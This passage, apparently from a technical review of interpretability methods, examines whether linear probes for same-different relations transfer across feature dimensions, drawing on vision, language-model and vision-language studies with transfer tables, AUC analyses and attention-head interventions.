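To find a shared direction, the researcher can train one probe on several dimensions together and test it on a dimension she left out. If *k* training dimensions each have their own private direction of strength 3, the best single probe gives weight 1 to the shared direction and 3/*k* to each private one. The average "same" score on the left-out dimension then lies 1/√(1 + 9/*k*) from the threshold. The comparison that matters is with a network that has only the private directions:

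| Training dimensions | Shared signal: trained dimensions | Shared signal: left-out dimension | No shared signal: trained dimensions | No shared signal: left-out dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 62% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 67% | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 72% | 91% | 50% |
| 20 | 89% | 80% | 75% | 50% |

A joint probe trained on five dimensions does well on all five even if they have no direction in common, because it can add up each dimension's own direction. Only its performance on the left-out dimension clearly distinguishes the two networks. Training on more dimensions also improves transfer slowly, since using five raises it only from 62% to 72%.

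She can estimate the accuracy that the scores would approach as she adds training dimensions. If *m* is the distance that corresponds to the left-out accuracy and *k* is the number of training dimensions, 1/*m*² equals 1 + 9/*k* in this example, which is 10 for one dimension and 5.5 for two. A straight line through these values, plotted against 1/*k*, reaches 1 when 1/*k* is zero. At that point *m* is also 1, which corresponds to 84% accuracy. Real dimensions differ in strength, so the estimate will be rough.

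Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the other four, but not to sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, and they conclude that a general direction exists. But they tested this joint probe on kinds of statement it had trained on, not on a left-out kind, and a sum of private directions would also do well on that test.

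As a second piece of evidence, they removed the joint probe's direction from the activations and trained another probe that also worked across the sets. They repeated this until they had five such directions at right angles to each other. If each set had only one private direction, removing the joint direction would leave nothing that worked for all of them. But each set could have several private directions, so the result makes a shared signal more plausible but doesn't prove it.

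Studies that tested probes on a left-out dataset or task disagree about how much training on several others helps. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a language model's answer was correct. Training on three datasets instead of one improved transfer to a left-out dataset in all five models tested. For three of the models, the improvement was 23 to 42 percentage points on two sets of questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on a mixture of tasks were still substantially less accurate on a new task. It also found that adding up the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks, and presents this as evidence that the separate probes' directions are nearly orthogonal. But in the example with a shared direction, the joint probe is exactly the average of the separate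 ones, so this finding can't show that nothing is shared, and the drop in accuracy on new tasks is better evidence.

Small cosines between probes can mislead as well. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on one dataset had AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, where refitting gave 0.99. It reports an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the two directions. If noise were equal in all directions, an AUC of 0.18 would require a cosine of about −0.4. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a plain cosine does not account for this.

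Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance of the target activations. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the unweighted cosine. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. When the target-trained probe is nearly perfect, its scores almost reproduce the labels, so part of that 98% arises because the weighted cosine and the AUC measure nearly the same thing.

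*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a procedure that would suit a same-different test. It reports the full transfer matrix, results from a probe for each left-out domain, and the angles between class directions, which it compares with the angles between directions from two halves of the same dataset. The layer was chosen from the training data, and the decision rules were fixed before the analyses were run.

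The network may still not use a direction found this way to produce its output. When Ying and colleagues added their general direction to the activations, performance got slightly worse, while adding directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers.

### Squiggles, characters, shapes and photographs

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, by Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, contains the best-known transfer matrix for sameness. Most of its results concern fine-tuned networks, though its appendix covers probes on frozen activations. The experiment used four kinds of object: random closed outlines (squiggles), handwritten characters, shapes with colours and textures, and photographs of everyday objects. Each kind had 1,600 objects, split into 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 100 for testing. Each training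 or test set had 6,400 pictures of two objects on a white background. In half of the pictures, the objects were the "same", meaning identical pixel for pixel.

They added a linear classifier to each pretrained network, adjusted all the weights on one set, then froze the network and tested it on all four. Median accuracies over five runs for a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP were:

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
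|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The network trained on squiggles transferred to everything. The one trained on shapes was perfect on photographs and at chance on squiggles. The ceilings are all above 99%, so none of the low scores can mean that the architecture is unable to learn the target. The AUCs show that the low scores have different causes:

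| Trained on, tested on | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy the AUC implies with a central threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, squiggles | 55.3% | 0.93 | About 85% |
| Shapes, characters | 55.4% | 0.91 | About 83% |
| Photographs, characters | 68.0% | 0.93 | About 85% |
| Shapes, squiggles | 50.0% | 0.62 | About 59% |
| Photographs, squiggles | 50.0% | 0.63 | About 59% |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread, so it is only a guide. The first three failures are mostly threshold shifts, but the last two are mostly not, because even a well-placed threshold would leave the network close to chance.

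The median also hides one failed run. Four of the five networks trained on squiggles transferred almost perfectly, but the fifth did much worse on all three other kinds of object. Two of the five CLIP ResNets trained on characters also did much worse than the others. The runs used the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training pictures, so a researcher who trained only one network might have reached the opposite conclusion.

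### Why transfer was so lopsided

In the set of shapes, "different" objects differ in colour, texture and shape, so a network can solve the task by comparing whichever feature is easiest. Squiggles always match in colour and texture, and "different" ones differ only in outline. A network that compares colour and texture would therefore classify every pair of squiggles as "same" and score 50%. Comparing outlines can work on all four sets, because "different" objects have different outlines in all of them.

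Tartaglini and colleagues tested this by separating the three features. They trained networks on the shapes in full colour, in greyscale, or as plain grey silhouettes, then showed them coloured pairs that matched on some features and not on others. These are the shares of "same" answers:

| Network and training pictures | Only colour matches | Colour and texture match | Colour and shape match | All three match |
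|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, full colour | 86% | 96% | 87% | 97% |
| CLIP, full colour | 12% | 89% | 41% | 100% |
| CLIP, greyscale | 2% | 59% | 26% | 100% |
| CLIP, silhouettes | 0% | 2% | 47% | 100% |

The network without pretraining had learned to compare colours. CLIP trained in full colour relied most on colour and texture together, and classified 89% of pairs as "same" when only their shapes differed. Every "different" pair of squiggles differs only in shape. The explanation also fits the threshold shifts, because on handwritten characters the colour and texture signals raise every score by about the same amount, and a weaker shape signal can still rank most pairs correctly.

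Colour and texture don't fully explain poor transfer, however. Training on silhouettes instead of full-colour shapes raised accuracy on characters from 56.0% to 93.3%, but accuracy on squiggles only reached 55.6%. The training set contains just 16 distinct silhouettes, which may be too few. Training on characters also transferred poorly to squiggles, although neither set has colour.

Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the network classifies two objects as the same when their internal representations are similar enough. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's vectors for pictures of squiggles had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for characters and 0.81 for photographs. If so, a similarity threshold that separates different characters would be too low for squiggles, but one high enough for squiggles would also work for characters and photographs.

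The squiggle-trained network's failures support this. On four of the more difficult sets from Puebla and Bowers, it classified at least 99.9% of pictures as "same". On three of the four, its average output for "same" was still higher when the objects matched. On rectangles, for example, the average was 3.82 for matching pairs and 3.45 for the rest. In most of the sets where the network failed, the vectors for two different objects were also more similar than those for two different squiggles.

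But training on similar objects isn't enough for transfer. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained CLIP on squares of random noise, whose vectors were even more similar, it reached 97% on shapes and photographs but only 65% on characters and 50% on squiggles. They suspect it compared small patches instead of whole outlines. Pretraining matters too. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels and fine-tuned on squiggles scored at most 66% on any of the other three kinds of object.

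In one of the sets from Puebla and Bowers, the squiggle-trained network had an AUC below 0.5. Every "different" pair in that set consists of an object and its mirror image. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested the network on mirrored versions of their own objects:

| Objects | Accuracy, ordinary "different" pairs | Accuracy, mirror-image "different" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 77.1% |
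| Characters | 97.7% | 51.6% |
| Photographs | 96.7% | 51.8% |

The network usually classified mirror images as "same", which suggests a different definition of sameness rather than an inability to compare. If it represented a shape and its mirror image identically, its AUC would be 0.5. The AUC was below that, so there must be some further cause.

### The same matrix for frozen probes

The appendix runs the transfer test on frozen activations, with linear probes on CLIP's final vector for each picture. For the vision transformer, the best probes scored:

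| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 81.9% | 51.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| Characters | 50.0% | 94.4% | 53.1% | 58.5% |
| Shapes | 50.0% | 50.0% | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 50.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

Squiggles were the best source for fine-tuned networks, but here they barely transferred. Fine-tuning must therefore have created a general comparison or aligned existing signals. Only shapes and photographs transferred to each other, possibly because both have colour and texture to compare.

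Tartaglini and colleagues find the failure between squiggles and characters odd, since the outline is the only thing to compare in both, and conclude that the probes must have picked up some other signal. A threshold shift could also explain the failure. Four of the twelve transfer scores are 50.0%. On 6,400 pictures, a probe that guessed at random would get that score only about 6% of the time, whereas one that gave every picture the same answer would always get it. The appendix gives no AUCs for these probes, so we can't tell from the table whether their directions carried any signal for the target.

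Every transfer score for the CLIP ResNet was between 49.8% and 52.5%. Its ceiling was only 62.4% on squiggles and 72.7% on characters, both below the 75% that a linear probe can reach without a comparison. Its failures on those two targets therefore provide little evidence about whether a shared direction exists.

After these experiments, *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* reported better results for convolutional networks trained with meta-learning, and work on vision transformers examined which step of the comparison fails.

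### Failure to encode and failure to compare

Lepori and colleagues tested this by repairing one step at a time. They trained vision transformers from random weights on 32 of the 256 colour-shape combinations and added extra training goals, called *auxiliary losses*.

The *disentanglement loss* targets how the network encodes features. At layer 3, small probes are trained to read an object's shape from one half of its activations and its colour from the other half. Training uses the probes' errors to adjust the network as well as the probes, which pushes the network to store the two features separately.

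The *pipeline loss* encourages the network to attend to the right things in the right order, but doesn't specify what to compute from them. It rewards attention within each object in layers 3 to 5 and between the two objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For relational match-to-sample, it also rewards attention between the two pairs in layers 8 and 9.

| Task | Extra training goal | Accuracy, familiar combinations | Accuracy, new combinations |
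|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| | Disentanglement | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| | Pipeline | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Relational match-to-sample | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| | Disentanglement | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| | Pipeline | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss alone considerably raised accuracy at comparing two objects, but relational match-to-sample needed both. With only the pipeline loss, the network reached 66.1% on its training pictures and stayed at chance on new ones, so it had memorised some of the training pictures.

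The pipeline loss affects both encoding and comparison, because attention within an object helps build its representation. Lepori and colleagues therefore also tested the parts of the loss separately on match-to-sample. Disentanglement plus attention between the objects of a pair gave 85.6% accuracy on familiar combinations. Without either one, accuracy fell back to about 50%, even with all the other parts in place. Leaving out attention within objects lowered accuracy by only a few points.

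A network can score at chance because it lacks usable features or because it doesn't compare them, and fixing one of these faults may not raise the score while the other remains. A researcher who had tried only the disentanglement loss on match-to-sample might have wrongly ruled out poor encoding as a cause.

The disentanglement loss supplies labels for colour and shape and also trains the network to represent them separately, so its success can't show whether the original network failed to encode these features or encoded them in a tangled form. These accuracies also come from trained networks tested on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes, which is a smaller step than moving from one feature dimension to another.

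The researcher can't add training objectives to a frozen network. To tell the two faults apart, she can compare the highest accuracy a linear probe can reach at each layer with the accuracy of a shape-classification probe and of a comparison probe trained on shape pairs.

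## Running the test on tokens and on vision-language models

Language models receive their input as separate tokens, so a researcher can test for sameness without creating images. A *tokeniser* splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. For each number the model looks up a vector, the token's *embedding*, which is its activation before the first layer. Two items match in *token identity* if they have the same number.

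### Why repeated tokens are easy to detect

The model starts from the same embedding each time a token recurs, apart from some information about position, and attention is well suited to finding exact copies. In the pictures, pixel noise kept any two red objects from being exactly alike.

In each layer, several *attention heads* run in parallel. To update a token, a head computes a *query* vector from that token and a *key* vector from each earlier token, then takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score. The higher an earlier token's score, the more the head copies from it. If the head's weights leave the embeddings roughly unchanged, a token scores highest with an earlier copy of itself.

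Suppose an attention head gives a score of 8 to an earlier copy of the token it is updating, gives 0 to every other earlier token, and skips the token itself. With one copy among 21 earlier tokens, the copy gets 99% of the attention. Without a copy, each of the 21 gets about 5%. The head therefore adds something different to the activations when a token repeats, and a linear probe can detect that difference.

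This works for any token in the vocabulary, so a probe trained on repeated letters will probably transfer to repeated digits and words. But such transfer requires only a detector of exact copies, the text equivalent of the image-identity detector, so it doesn't show that the network would treat two different tokens as the same in any respect.

Text also allows a check that pictures don't. In most current language models, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the first item's activations can't depend on the second item. A probe that reads only those activations should perform at chance in every layer. If it does better, some items probably occur more often in matching pairs than in mismatched ones.

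### A split from letters to digits, words and nonsense

For the source, the researcher might choose eight letters, which form eight matching pairs and 56 ordered mismatches. She shows each matching pair seven times as often as each mismatch to balance the two classes. Each pair appears in a short prompt such as "k, then k", and the probe reads the last token of the second item. She then tests the probe on digits, common words and nonsense strings. For letters, digits and words, she should check that each item is a single token at its position in the prompt, because many tokenisers give a word different token IDs at the start of a line and after a space.

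Nonsense strings usually take several tokens. If the tokeniser splits "blick" into "bl" and "ick", and "smick" into "sm" and "ick", a detector of repeated tokens would report a match at the second "ick" even though the strings differ. Half of the mismatched pairs should therefore share their last token, and the other half should share their first.

Because a copy detector can pass all of this, she also needs pairs that match in some respects and not in others:

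| Pair | Copy detector | Compares spelling | Compares letters, ignoring case | Compares meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa, sofa | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| sofa, sofa split into "so" and "fa" | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| sofa, Sofa | Different | Different | Same | Same |
| sofa, couch | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| sofa, lamp | Different | Different | Different | Different |

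The middle three rows have no single correct label, so an overall accuracy would mean little. For each row, she can build mismatches of the same form, such as "sofa" with "Lamp" for the change of case, and calculate the AUC for separating the row's original pairs from these mismatches. If the AUC is high for exact copies and near 0.5 for everything else, the probe is detecting only exact copies.

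A high AUC for case or synonyms may only reflect similar embeddings, which words such as "sofa" and "couch" tend to have. To check this, she can use mismatched pairs that are equally similar. "Sofa" and "chair" might work if the cosine between their embeddings is about the same as for "sofa" and "couch". For the split word, she can feed the model "so" and "fa" as separate tokens. The word rarely appears in that form, so a low score may come from the unusual input. She can check this by asking the model to define the split word.

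The distance between the items and their position in the prompt matter too. An attention head can learn to attend a fixed number of tokens back, which would work as long as every prompt had the same layout. The researcher can train with one to ten filler words between the items, test with fifty, and move the pair to different places in the prompt. She should choose the layout before the label, as with the spacing of objects in pictures.

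The last shortcut is detecting repetition anywhere in the prompt. If nothing else repeats, a prompt with a matching pair has one fewer distinct token than a prompt with a non-matching pair. To block this, she can alternate two pairs, as in "p, k, p, k", and base the label only on whether the second and fourth items match. The first and third items match in half of the prompts, independently of the label. A detector that responds to any repeat then scores 75%.

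### Identity rules: ABA and ABB

Three-token patterns can also control the number of repeats. ABA and ABB both contain two distinct tokens and one repeat, but the third token matches the first only in ABA. A detector of *adjacent* repeats would still tell them apart, so the contrast works best alongside varied spacing.

The patterns come from studies of infants, who heard syllable sequences such as "ga ti ga" and then listened longer to sequences of new syllables that broke the pattern. *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?* (Thoma and Roth, 2022) adapts this design to BERT, XLNet and GPT-2, three language models from 2018 and 2019. Thoma and Roth gave each model 16 sequences of one pattern, followed by a sequence made from other tokens. They then added up the model's *surprisal* on the second and third tokens of that last sequence. Surprisal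 is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to a token. Each surprisal value they report is an average of 12,288 measurements.

ABA and ABB test sequences begin with the same two tokens, so the gap between them comes from the third. Subtracting one published average from the other gives that gap in bits:

| Model | ABA minus ABB, after ABA examples | ABA minus ABB, after ABB examples |
|---|---|---|
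| BERT | 1.75 | 1.68 |
| XLNet | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| GPT-2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A model that had learned the rule would have a negative gap after ABA examples. All three models instead gave the latest token a higher probability than the earlier one, and the examples made almost no difference. BERT's gap of 1.75 bits means that the latest token was about 3.4 times as probable. Familiar sequences from the models' training text did not produce the infants' pattern either.

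Thoma and Roth were cautious about the cause. They suggested that isolated tokens might be a poor substitute for syllables, or that the models might have been too small. In an informal trial, the largest GPT-3 model available to them completed an ABA pattern with new syllables, but smaller versions failed.

Later work has overtaken the negative result. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a rule in random tokens and the first two tokens of a third. It completed 95% of the problems correctly. To find out how, they wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token ended an ABA example in one and an ABB example in the other. They copied the output of individual heads between the prompts and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the other rule. This and a companion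 test for literal tokens picked out three groups of heads:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early layers, third token of each example | Find the earlier copy of the token and encode its role, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | Middle layers, end of the prompt | Predict which role comes next |
| Retrieval | Late layers, end of the prompt | Fetch the token that has this role |

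Switching off the most important heads in any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Switching off unimportant heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all heads were off. The symbolic induction heads had little in common (a correlation of 0.13) with ordinary induction heads, which continue a literally repeated sequence.

In the early heads, the third token attends to the first in ABA and to the second in ABB, which fits the copy detection described above. Copy detection can therefore be part of an abstract rule as well as a shortcut. The heads' output mostly reflects the token's role, though some information about the token itself remains, so a probe on the third token in these layers may transfer to tokens that weren't in its training data. But the rule depends on exact copies, so the experiment gives no reason to expect transfer to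 synonyms or changes of case.

### A decoder that transfers perfectly or not at all

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether linear probes transfer between the ABA and ABB rules. They trained small 12-layer language models from scratch on both kinds of problem, then fitted probes on problems that followed one rule and tested them on the other. The probes read the final position, and the last two tokens always came from the same pair.

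On ABA problems the correct answer is always the A token, so a probe trained to identify the A token also learns to identify the answer. On ABB problems the answer is the B token, and the two labels become opposites:

| Layers | Accuracy for the token's role | Accuracy for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 7–11 | 0% | 100% |

The same probe can transfer perfectly or fail completely, depending on how the researcher labels the target. The early result is less impressive than it looks, because the final token is the B token and its embedding is enough to identify the roles. In the late result, the probe is clearly reading the prepared answer. A same-different probe at the end of the prompt therefore needs the response-word swap described earlier.

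Li and Webb also tested what makes a model develop a general code for roles. They added the difference between the average ABB and ABA activations at the third token and counted how often the answer switched to the other rule. When the models first reached 95% accuracy, the answer never switched in those trained on 50 different tokens, but nearly always switched in those trained on 500 or more. Models with small vocabularies developed the code later if training continued. Networks without attention also developed it, so the code doesn't require attention.

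In another series, some tokens appeared only as A in training and others only as B. When every token had a fixed role, the models still solved ordinary test problems almost perfectly, but the intervention had almost no effect. When Li and Webb then swapped the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed the test, while models with larger vocabularies passed.

The reversed test suits a same-different probe trained on natural text. Such a probe could learn which words usually repeat, since "the" recurs constantly and "sofa" rarely does. The researcher can check for this by testing the probe on matching pairs of rare words and mismatched pairs of common ones.

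### Matching objects or matching relations

Most vision-language models convert each picture into tokens and process these together with the text tokens, so a researcher can probe the image tokens or the text tokens. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied a version of relational match-to-sample in which matching the objects leads to a different choice from matching the relation.

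The model sees two sample pictures with the same nonsense name, such as "XXX", and chooses which of two further pictures is also an XXX. Each sample shows three objects of one shape, whose colours and sizes follow patterns such as small-large-small. The *relational match* keeps the patterns but has a new shape and, where possible, new colours and sizes. The *object match* reuses objects from the samples and breaks the pattern. Minegishi and colleagues ran 729 trials with the options in both orders, so a preference for one letter cancels out. They report how often each model chose the relational match:

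| Model | Direct answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100% | 98.8% |

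These rates measure a preference, since neither choice is wrong. A rate near 50% means the model favours neither option, and a rate well below 50% means it prefers familiar objects. Within each open family, the largest models chose the relation far more often than the smallest. Models also generally chose the relation more often when pictures contained more objects. InternVL3-14B's rate rose from 10% with two objects to 83% with twenty. Random variation in colour and size lowered the rate, especially in smaller models.

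The object match mixes shapes, while the samples and the relational match each have only one, so a model could have chosen the relational match just because its shapes are uniform. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the object match a single shape as well, the rates of six models, all of which already strongly favoured the relation, changed by less than two points. The strongest models differed on a harder relation, in which the samples shared only the number of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match in 99.0% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.0% and GPT-5.4 in 82.5%.

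The relational match always repeats a colour pattern in colour and a size pattern in size, so a model can do well without treating the two as the same kind of relation. To test whether it does, the researcher could give the samples a small-large-small pattern in a single colour and offer a red-blue-red pattern in a single size as the relational match.

### Early object layers and late relational layers

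To follow the choice through the network, Minegishi and colleagues took the activations at each picture's last token and calculated the cosine for every pair of the four pictures. They correlated these six cosines with two ideal patterns. In the object pattern, only the object match resembles the samples, and in the relational pattern, only the relational match does. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the early layers fitted the object pattern better. The relational pattern fitted better from about 45% of the network's depth in the 4B model and 30% in the 9B model, but it never did in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

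Part of this crossover comes from the arithmetic of the scores. Across the six pairs, the two ideal patterns have a correlation of −0.5, so a layer that fits one perfectly scores −0.5 on the other. A rise in the relational score therefore tends to lower the object score, even if the network loses no information about the objects.

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible for the choice in Gemma-4-26B. They ran the same trial with the relational match as picture A and as picture B, copied one head's output at the answer position from one run to the other, and measured how much the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" changed. Most heads had little effect. The head that pushed the choice most strongly towards the relational match was near the end of the network, and the one that pushed it most strongly towards the object match was in the middle.

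But the two runs differ in the correct letter as well as in the position of the relational match, so a head that merely passes on the chosen letter would have the same effect. That seems quite possible for a head so close to the output. Two results count against it as a full explanation. In some other models, the strongest relational head was only halfway to two-thirds of the way through the model. And removing the three strongest relational heads hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles whose answers are grids, more than removing three random heads did.

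When they removed those heads in the matching task, step-by-step reasoning made up for the loss:

| Heads removed from Gemma-4-26B | Direct answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest relational heads | 50.0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 60 judgements. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't need these heads to reach the answer when it reasons. It can write down the pattern in its reasoning text and then read what it wrote.

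These experiments measure similarity and causal effect. None of them trains a probe on one kind of match and tests it on another, so they don't show that a same-different probe would transfer. They do suggest trying a probe on the picture tokens in the middle and late layers, since early layers may mostly reflect the objects. The probe should also be applied before the model writes any reasoning, because a probe at the end of that text could detect a written conclusion such as "the colours match".

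### Comparing objects across two images

A model can also compare two things correctly in one part of the network without the result reaching its answer. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, studied this with questions about two images. The first image contained a marked reference point or shape, and the model had to find its counterpart among four candidates in the second. Some counterparts were exact copies of irregular outlines. Others were the same point on a surface photographed from another angle, or the same part of a different object, such as the left ear of another cat.

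Zhang compared three measures: the model's answers, a linear probe at the position where it answers, and a readout that compares the tokens covering the reference with those covering each candidate. Before comparing the answers with the probe, he corrected them for any bias towards particular letters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing gives 25%, the results were:

| Counterpart | Model's answers | Answer-position probe minus corrected answers | Token readout minus answer-position probe |
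|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 41% | +21.3 points | +36.0 points |
| Same point, new angle | 77.0% | +2.6 points | +5.8 points |
| Same part, different object | 43.8% | −2.7 points | +16.3 points |

For exact copies, the answer position contains information that the model's answers don't reflect. For parts of different objects, a probe at that position does no better than the model, even though the image tokens contain enough information for a comparison made outside the model. Probing only one position would have missed one of these two failures.

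The token readout needs care because it makes the comparison itself. It identified the exact copies perfectly, and was already near its highest accuracy on the output of the vision encoder, which processes each image separately. It was only comparing identical pixels, so matching objects need to vary in a two-image test just as they do in a single picture. The markers can also mislead. In one model, the readout reached 78.0% accuracy on points seen from a new angle using the markers alone, compared with 80.4% using the full images. Zhang removed the markers for the readout in the table.

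He also tested whether the model uses what the answer-position probe reads. Removing or amplifying the probe's directions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. This is only moderate evidence that the model doesn't use them on exact copies, because the layer was hard to influence. Even a large push towards another answer letter changed no more than 3.8% of the answers on exact copies, though random pushes changed far fewer.

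The comparison itself depends on a small set of heads through which tokens of the second image attend to the first. When Zhang spread these heads' attention evenly over the first image, keeping its total amount the same, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B fell by 16 to 32 points on exact copies and on points seen from a new angle. The same change to other heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. Changing the first set of heads barely affected accuracy on parts of different objects, but training only those heads raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%.

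In vision-language models, the second image comes later in the sequence, so the first image's tokens can't contain the result of the comparison. One same-different probe should read the second object's tokens, and a separate probe should read the answer position. If the probe on the object's tokens transfers from colour to shape but the probe at the answer position doesn't, the model may have a general same-different signal that doesn't reach the answer.

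### A mark of relevance that transfers between tasks

The question in the prompt can also change what the image tokens contain. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question before the image and looked for a signal that marks the objects relevant to the question. For example, a red heart is relevant to "How many shapes are red in the image?", but a green triangle isn't. A linear probe for relevance on an object's tokens was near chance in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and most accurate in the middle to late layers. With no text, or with a plain description of the objects instead of a question, the probe stayed at chance.

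To test whether the signal transfers, they ran each image with two questions that made different objects relevant and averaged the resulting change in an object's activations. They then added this average change to the activations of an irrelevant object or subtracted it from those of a relevant one. For example, if the model had correctly counted one green shape, adding the change to a blue cross's activations should make the model answer "two".

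The vector produced the predicted answer in about 60% of counting trials. It did so in nearly all trials of a task that asked whether a shape was present and a spatial task that asked which object stood beside another. Vectors from one task generally worked in the others, except that the vector from the spatial task did not transfer well to counting. Vectors from simple drawings also worked on photographs. Random vectors of the same length did worse throughout.

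Song and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task, and the transfer they report is of the vectors used in their interventions. A researcher could complete the test by applying the counting probe to the spatial task without refitting it. The interventions covered 15 layers at a time, so they don't identify a single best layer for a probe.

For a same-different probe, the order of question and image matters most. If the image comes first, its tokens are the same whichever dimension the question asks about, because they can't attend to later words. The cue in design C would then have no effect on a probe that reads those tokens. To avoid this, the researcher can either put "Do the colours match?" before the picture or read positions after the question.

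However, putting the question first creates a new shortcut. If the question is "Which shape has the same colour as the circle?", the model may mark a matching object as relevant, and a probe could detect that mark in both the colour task and the shape task. Asking "Do the two shapes match in colour?" avoids this because it makes both objects relevant whether they match or not.
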